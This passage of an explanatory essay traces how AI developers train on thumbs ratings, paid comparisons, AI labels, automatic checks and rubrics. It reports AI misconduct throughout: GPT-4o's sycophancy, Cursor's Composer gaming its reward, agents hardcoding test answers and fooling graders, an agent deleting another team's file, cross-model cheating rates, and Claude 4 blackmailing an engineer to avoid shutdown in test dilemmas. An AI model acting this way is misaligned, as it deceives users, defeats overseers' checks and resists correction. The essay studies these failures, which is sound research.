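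The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were harder to quantify, but they did not depend on those clicks.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

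OpenAI published a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the detailed one. In it, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement included a promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs before the April update. In its detailed statement, OpenAI said the update "introduced" the thumbs reward, which suggests the reward was new. But in the shorter statement, it described teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its normal practice. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs for something else, such as choosing training examples. If thumbs had already served as a reward, their weight or their combination with the other changes would be a more likely cause than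 thumbs themselves. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

OpenAI said that the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It did not give low cost as its reason for adding the signal. A thumbs-down is a sensible reason to investigate an answer, but a thumbs-up is less informative because people may click it for an answer that is pleasant but wrong.

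### Meta keeps paying for comparisons

The fullest account of training a chatbot on users' behaviour is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed them from its own Llama 3.1 model between January 2024 and April 2025, and launched the service publicly in July 2024.

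Meta's stated goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the service. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. For each new version, Meta gave about 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week, then calculated

lift = 100 × (new average / old average − 1)

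Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These figures are weak evidence of whether people benefited, because engagement can differ from what users want, as it did on Twitter.

Engagement itself can't directly guide training, because Meta learns the result only after people have used a finished model. The team therefore trained other models to predict which replies would be engaging. Paid annotators saw two replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on their choices. It also trained separate models on five signals from users:

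- continuing the conversation within 10 minutes
- reacting with a "love" emoji
- reacting with a thumbs-up
- reacting with a thumbs-down
- writing explicit feedback

For most of these signals, the team used ordinary classification. If s is 1 when the user gives the signal and 0 otherwise, and u is the model's score for the reply, the loss is

−[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

This formula does not need a second reply or a special method such as KTO, so the mathematics of pairwise training did not prevent Meta from using thumbs ratings.

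### Version 12 and the limits of thumbs

Meta's millions of users produced free signals about what it wanted to increase, but it still made paid comparisons the main reward. Nie and colleagues explain that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control what annotators compared and how carefully they did it. This is probably the strongest evidence in the history of chatbots that companies don't simply use the cheapest signal.

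In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up clicks and continued chats mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. But the team found four reasons not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning:

- **Late clicks.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
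- **Clicks at the end.** Users tended to click when a conversation was ending, and models often say flattering things at that point. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- **Different habits in different chats.** The ratio of positive to negative signals varied between, for example, romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict thumbs by recognising the kind of chat, without judging the reply.
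- **Earlier messages.** A user who was already happy might approve of a mediocre reply, so the models paid too much attention to the mood of the conversation.

The team became more cautious after version 12, which had learned to earn high scores from the reward model without becoming more engaging. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's reply above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which the team later reduced by changing its data and its instructions to annotators.

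The team then set a limit of 65% on this score, with 60% as the ideal, and the next three versions improved engagement again. The team kept the thumbs-up and continued-chat models only to help rank replies in rejection sampling. In this procedure, a model writes several replies to a prompt, the scoring models rank them, and the best reply becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough. A flawed score does less damage here than in reinforcement learning, because it only affects which of the already written replies is selected, and the model doesn't keep changing its replies to raise the score.

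Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for restricting thumbs ratings, but they do not make clear whether user signals were part of its reward, so the failure may have come from the reward model trained on paid comparisons. The failure is good evidence that any learned reward can mislead if developers optimise it too hard, but weaker evidence about thumbs in particular.

Meta had to keep paying for new comparisons as its models and users changed. A reward model trained on choices collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.5% of those in a December batch, when guessing would give 50%. Adding the newer data to the training raised this to 74.2%. Meta could save money on each comparison by using one annotator instead of three. When three annotators judged the same replies, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen opinion did about as well as one trained only on cases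 where all three agreed.

User traffic was most clearly valuable as a source of prompts. In one A/B test, Meta trained one copy of a model on recent conversations and another on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth. Meta got the prompts free from its users and paid for the judgements, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

### Feedback hidden in conversations

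Most users never click a thumb, but many comment on an answer in their next message. They may rephrase the request, ask for a missing detail or point out a mistake. These comments can be more informative than a thumb because they often describe what was wrong.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' messages in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat contains everyday conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. They labelled about 110 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

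Finding this feedback automatically was harder. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only about 36% of the feedback they had marked, and about 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Chat logs may cost nothing to keep, but developers still have to extract a usable signal from them.

Training a model to repeat whatever users praised could also make it easier to misuse. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

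The researchers first tried KTO, treating praised answers as good and answers that drew complaints as bad. The results ranged from a large improvement to a decline, depending on the model, the data and the test. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint in the prompt, and trained two small models to imitate the new answers. The table shows the results for one of the two models, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat data.

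| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers after complaints, without seeing them | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers after complaints, using them | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped most on short questions and did worst on hard ones. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users meant may follow detailed instructions less closely. On the harder test, the best method was copying a better model's answers to random prompts, which uses no user feedback.

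### Whether the tests miss the benefit

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose earlier method Liu and colleagues had tested, offered another explanation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that the feedback works but that AI judges fail to detect the improvement.

The researchers started with 500 difficult requests and strong answers to them, then had a model insert errors into the answers. Some errors removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every user. They then asked two models to improve each faulty answer, with and without simulated user feedback, and repeated the test with 1,000 real comments from public chat logs.

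| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and had a strong AI judge compare the two answers. In real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In conversations with inserted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. A developer who relied on such a judge could discard a useful source of feedback because the judge had missed the error too.

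The results for inserted errors are fairly convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong and their automatic check for fixes agreed well with human annotators. For real conversations, the agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so those figures are much less reliable. Only about 48% of the real comments applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given feedback, but a developer shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. The experiment tested only whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, so it doesn't show whether training on many such comments makes a better model.

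### Polite users and repeated training

Mistakes in reading feedback can build up when a model learns from its users every day. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small models that practised tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The main task was buying products in a simulated online shop. He ran 127 trials lasting up to a year across five experiments, varying how the judge decided which attempts had succeeded.

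When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. The score rose at first and then fell when the model judged its own work. Kongsilp also built a separate model that judged success from the user's reaction. One version counted politeness as approval, giving the top score to a failed purchase after a simulated user thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. In three of five trials, one to three such errors caused the model to mostly stop buying anything after the first night.

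The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted as successes 1% of the cases where users complained politely or gave up, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five trials scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 the model reached with true outcomes. But the stricter judge accepted few attempts, and by day 60 those four trials had fallen to between 9 and 22.

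Users' reactions were misleading when the users did not know the outcome. In a simulated customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had changed the right record. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it.

The models were very small, and Kongsilp designed the shop's users himself, so these numbers may not apply to commercial chatbots. The customer-service result is more general, because even a perfect interpretation of users' feedback can't reveal what they don't know, and people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice often lack the relevant knowledge.

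### Coding tools and accepted suggestions

Programmers can judge better because they can run the code and have to work with it afterwards. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two products on what its users do with the code it suggests.

The first product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, contrast their approach with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paid labels. They give a simplified version of their reward:

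| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects a suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets a higher expected reward by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. Reinforcement learning can use this reward directly, without preference pairs or a reward model.

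The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw far fewer unwanted ones. This was an improvement for people who found bad suggestions distracting, though these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

Cursor later used a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. The website Daily Dose of DS dates the company's announcement to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can turn users' reactions into a new version of the model about every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Edit survival is a better measure than acceptance because programmers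 often find mistakes after accepting an edit.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward to fix this too. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because users who want to get work done will notice them. The GPT-4o case suggests that this depends on the product, because many ChatGPT users liked the flattery.

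Cursor's experience supports a version of the cost explanation. The company had an enormous supply of single judgements, and it chose a method that could use them without turning them into pairs. But it also needed software that could collect reactions and release new models several times a day. Tab's training works properly only on suggestions from the current model, so old logs are of limited use. A university group therefore could not copy this approach just by obtaining Cursor's data.

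### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects comparisons from the public. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site combines these votes into a ranking by giving each model a Bradley-Terry score, chosen so that the scores fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. It presents the scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings:

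P(model a beats model b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of votes that are not ties. The formula also lets the site rank two models that users have never compared directly, as long as a chain of votes involving other models connects them.

The calculation that ranks models from public votes is nearly the same one developers use to train reward models, except that it scores whole models instead of single answers. The ranking therefore favours models trained on comparisons. A method based on expert corrections might make a model more accurate, but the model would rank higher only if voters noticed the difference. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences.

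Arena voters may not be typical users. Liu and colleagues found that the Arena conversations they studied were shorter than those in WildChat and contained more odd or poorly defined requests, because people had come to test the models.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Some companies could also improve their rank without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies privately tested several versions of a model on the site and could choose which scores to make public. Publishing only the best score inflates a company's result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average, while a rival that tested only one version gets no such advantage.

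The paper also found large differences in access to data. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%. The site showed closed models to visitors more often than open-weight models, and removed fewer of the closed ones. In the paper's experiments, adding a limited amount of Arena data to training raised performance on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to a relative 112%. This shows that a company can gain a lot on such a test by training on similar data, but it doesn't mean that the models became twice as good at other work.

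Arena was still at least a point of reference in late 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, from October, uses it as its example of a ranking based on human preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their 500 difficult requests from a newer version of ArenaHard, so Arena's prompts also shape research that does not use its rankings.

The site's effect on the choice of training methods is harder to establish. Developers had settled on comparisons before it existed, so it can't be why they started, although it may have given them a reason to continue. It also changed who could get comparisons cheaply. The public votes for free, but the two companies with the largest estimated shares of the data could easily have paid for their own comparisons.

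## What changed when AI labels and automatic checks became cheap

Between 2022 and 2025, two new sources of feedback became much cheaper than human judgement. AI models got good enough to judge other models' answers, and developers learned to train on automatic checks. If data cost decides which methods become standard, practice should have changed soon after each source became cheap. Practice did change, but developers replaced human labelers much sooner than they replaced the pairwise format.

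### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, eight months after its paper on training with crowdworkers' comparisons. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without using any human labels to identify harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had AI models apply them in two stages.

The first stage produces answers to imitate:

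1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It often complies.
2. The model criticises its own answer using a principle drawn at random. In the wifi example, it notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It goes through steps 2 and 3 four times, with a new draw each time.
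4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stays useful.

The second stage is RLHF with a different judge:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. Another AI model reads both answers and a randomly drawn principle, then gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
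4. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

An AI judge can supply a probability where a crowdworker supplies a choice, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs only a small change to use it. If the judge gives answer a a probability p of being better, the loss becomes

loss = −[p log σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − p) log σ(r_b − r_a)]

With p at 0.7, this loss is smallest when the scores differ by 0.85, so the reward model learns a moderate preference. Training on a plain choice would keep pushing the scores apart. Anthropic found that probabilities worked much better than plain choices. But when the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, and the researchers had to restrict them to between 40% and 60%.

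Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn how AI could help supervise other AI and to stop the assistant from dodging sensitive questions. They also wanted to make its goals readable, since nobody can take in the combined meaning of tens of thousands of labels, and to change those goals without collecting new human labels each time. Avoiding new labels saves time and may save money, but Anthropic did not give saving money as a main reason.

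Crowdworkers judged the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, but some of the improvement came from better instructions. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, under instructions that ended up rewarding evasive answers. For the new comparison, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal. When trained too much, the new model became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

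### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a fairer test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took human-labeled comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a small language model, and asked people to judge the models' outputs.

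| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model. After an adjustment for length, their win rates on summaries fell to 61% and 59%.

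Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure uses GPT-4's list price in 2023, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. For each pair, the judge read about 830 tokens (word fragments) and wrote 61. It did this twice, once in each order, to cancel position bias:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The human figure is based on 304 words of reading at Google's own list price for labelling, about 11 cents per 50 words. It leaves out the cost of training annotators, and the AI figure leaves out the cost of setting up the judge. By 2026 the gap had widened from about 11 times to at least 100 times, by Lambert's estimate.

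Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. The figures were 74% against 79% on summaries, and 68% against 76% on helpfulness. The language models trained with the two kinds of reward model were still about equally good, perhaps because they were too small to benefit from the more accurate one. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not help.

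This comes close to isolating the effect of price, since quality stayed about the same while the cost fell by more than 90%. Open research groups did switch to AI labels. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, got most of Tülu 3's comparisons from an AI judge. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for tasks where human labels are "scarce, costly, or inconsistent", so its reasons include both cost and merit. Cost seems to be a good explanation for whether people or AI made the labels.

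It is a weaker explanation for the form of the labels. Lee and colleagues also tried doing without pairs, by having the AI judge grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average grade, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 5, the score is their weighted average, 6.9. People preferred summaries from a model trained directly on these scores to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's comparisons were first used to train a reward model. When the two trained models were compared with each other, the one trained directly on scores won 60% of the time. Part of its advantage may have come from more current feedback, since the judge scored the current model's answers while the reward model had learned from older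 ones. Even so, the AI judge gave a useful signal without comparing pairs of answers.

### Scores turned back into pairs

UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, shows how durable the pairwise format was. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by various language models. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also gave each answer a written critique and an overall score.

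The best-known early use of the dataset discarded most of this information. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data, trained its Zephyr model on one pair of answers per prompt. The highest-scoring answer was the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, was the loser. If the four answers scored 9, 8.5, 8 and 3, the pair might be 9 and 8.5 or 9 and 3, and training would treat either one simply as a win for the first answer. Tülu 3 used much the same procedure a year later.

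Hugging Face needed pairs because it trained Zephyr with DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. The method starts from the usual goal of RLHF, with β as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

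r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other, what remains is the DPO loss given earlier, here written out in full:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

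Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63.

This calculation is about as simple as training on demonstrations. Zephyr's DPO training took a few hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr has 7 billion parameters, but it scored higher on MT-Bench than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 also grades that test, so Zephyr had an advantage from learning GPT-4's preferences.

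In this case, the pairwise format no longer saved money on labels, because GPT-4 had already graded every answer, and converting the grades to pairs lost information. Habit only partly explains why the format persisted. Pairs cancelled a quantity that nobody could compute, and they let small teams avoid the computing and engineering that reinforcement learning requires. Tools and computing costs therefore explain DPO better than data costs do. The format may also have lasted because it worked better, since Bansal and colleagues got somewhat better reward models from an AI judge's comparisons than from its ratings.

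### Rewards from answer keys and tests

Verifiable rewards eventually gave developers a reason to do without preference pairs. The Allen Institute for AI popularised the approach with Tülu 3 in November 2024. Its model answered mathematics problems with known answers and followed instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit. It received a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The researchers found that the check worked better alone than with a reward model's score added, apparently because the score added noise.

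DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on such checks far more heavily for its R1 model in January 2025. An early version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and learned without any demonstrations or human preferences. One reward was for accuracy, measured by comparing final answers with a key or running code against tests. The other was for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

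DeepSeek avoided a reward model in this part of the training mainly because the language model might learn to exploit it over a long run. It added that retraining a reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. The price of human labels was not among its reasons. For requests without a checkable answer, the final R1 model still learned from reward models trained on preferences.

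Both DeepSeek models used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question and each gets a reward. GRPO then measures how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. With four answers and a reward of 1 for a correct one, the advantages are:

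| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | None to penalise |

A rare success on a hard question changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually needed an extra neural network, often as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computing. Tülu 3 had used verifiable rewards with an earlier algorithm, so they did not depend on GRPO.

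GRPO still learns by comparing answers, even though no one has to choose between two of them. If every answer in a group passes its test, the model learns nothing from that group.

Automatic checks were cheap for years before they became a standard way to train chat models, which fits poorly with the data-cost explanation. The GSM8K mathematics problems had come with a free answer key since 2021, and programmers had long written tests. The table suggests a reason for the delay. A model learns nothing from a group of answers if none of them is correct, so models probably had to be able to solve some of the problems before cheap checks were of much use.

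### How developers combine the signals

AI labels and automatic checks have mostly supplemented human comparisons rather than replaced them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes automatic checks for mathematics and code. For open-ended requests, the model compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria, and Moonshot uses results from the checkable tasks to keep the model's judgement accurate. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (December 2025) describes automatic rewards for reasoning and for using software tools. For other tasks, it describes an AI judge with separate criteria for each prompt.

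In 2025, Moonshot's AI judge still chose between two answers, although it could have graded each one separately. Moonshot's report doesn't show whether the company kept this method out of habit or because it gave better results.

Accounts from 2026 show a similar mixture. Meta still used paid comparisons as the main reward for its social-media characters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had a reward model for RLHF in May, alongside model-written documents, demonstrations and a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks. Developers rarely publish how much weight they give each signal, so it is hard to say how much human comparisons still matter. But they remain in use after several years of much cheaper alternatives, which a simple version of the cost explanation would not predict.

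### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

No program can check the quality of medical advice the way it can check a sum. Rubric rewards are an attempt to come closer to that kind of check. Someone writes a list of criteria for a prompt, each worth a number of points, and an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets. Lambert traces the method to the AI judges that developers first built to get cheaper comparisons.

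OpenAI's HealthBench, a test released in May 2025, shows what good criteria require. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 distinct criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Criteria can add or subtract up to 10 points. The score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points available

Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that says to call an ambulance but recommends a drug without asking about allergies or other symptoms scores (10 − 6) / 15, or 27%. A comparison would record only whether the answer was judged better than another.

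OpenAI did not publish what the doctors' work cost. A rubric is expensive to write but cheap to reuse on new answers, whereas a comparison applies only to the answers somebody read. If a doctor earned $50 for writing the criteria for one question, and the criteria were then used to score 500 answers during training, the doctor's work would cost 10 cents per answer. Running the AI judge would add a cost for each criterion or answer it checked.

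Developers can also have AI write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had AI write them using reference answers as a guide. Models trained on these rubrics did better on HealthBench questions than models trained on a single overall grade from an AI judge. Rubrics written without reference answers were less useful, which suggests the expert knowledge in those answers still mattered.

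AI may be improving more slowly on work that is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved quickly on those. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

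If the data-cost explanation is right, we would expect a gap this wide, because developers can produce almost unlimited training signals for mathematics and code but not for judging whether a research question is worth asking. The gap would also appear if open-ended work were harder, or if it depended on abilities that models can't learn well from any available feedback. Medicine may eventually help distinguish these explanations. If models improve sharply in fields where developers have paid for detailed rubrics, but not in equally difficult fields without them, the supply of feedback is probably the main obstacle.

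### Cheating on cheap checks

An automatic check only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to pass it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. Reward hacking also occurs in finished products, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into a program so that it passes its tests, and some that reason openly about fooling the grader.

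The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using.

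| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also places open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

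These rates do not show that cheap training data caused the cheating, because Gray Swan measured finished models, which differ in size, purpose and safety training as well as in their rewards. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All these companies probably train on automatic checks to some extent, so the lowest rates suggest that training on such checks does not always produce a model that cheats often.

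*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, offers more direct evidence about training. It gave the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share a pretrained base. R1-Zero, which had learned from automatic checks, cheated substantially more often. The checks may not be the whole reason, because this is only one pair of models and V3 had also received other kinds of training.

Thaman also found that simple changes to make the test environment harder to exploit reduced cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without making the agents less successful. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A good check therefore takes more work than a bad one, because someone has to find and close the loopholes, and may have to do so again as tasks get harder. The near-zero price of a single automatic judgement doesn't include this work.

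### Training on model-written documents

Since 2025, Anthropic has used Claude to test what training on cheap AI-written text can achieve when nobody labels the text as better or worse. Claude 4 had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude's training in good behaviour, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without the software tools that agents use. The chat data had been good enough for chatbots, but Anthropic was now building agents.

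The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of them, kept the responses in which it behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate those responses. They then measured how often the model still misbehaved when tests tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
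| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with the ethical reasons explained | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons explained (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite by Claude | 19% |

Filtering the first set of responses with Anthropic's existing reward model worked even worse than the 15% in the table. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model was poor at judging good behaviour in these situations. Years of preference data helped little here because the data did not cover this setting.

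The advice data worked best for its size, even though the user faces the dilemma in these conversations and Claude only gives advice. Claude drafted each conversation, then rewrote its answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which is now much longer than the 16 principles of 2022. Most of the improvement came from this rewriting, which closely resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI.

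In other experiments, the researchers trained Claude on AI-written documents about the constitution and AI-written stories about AI characters behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Claude learned the contents of the constitution better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as chat, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

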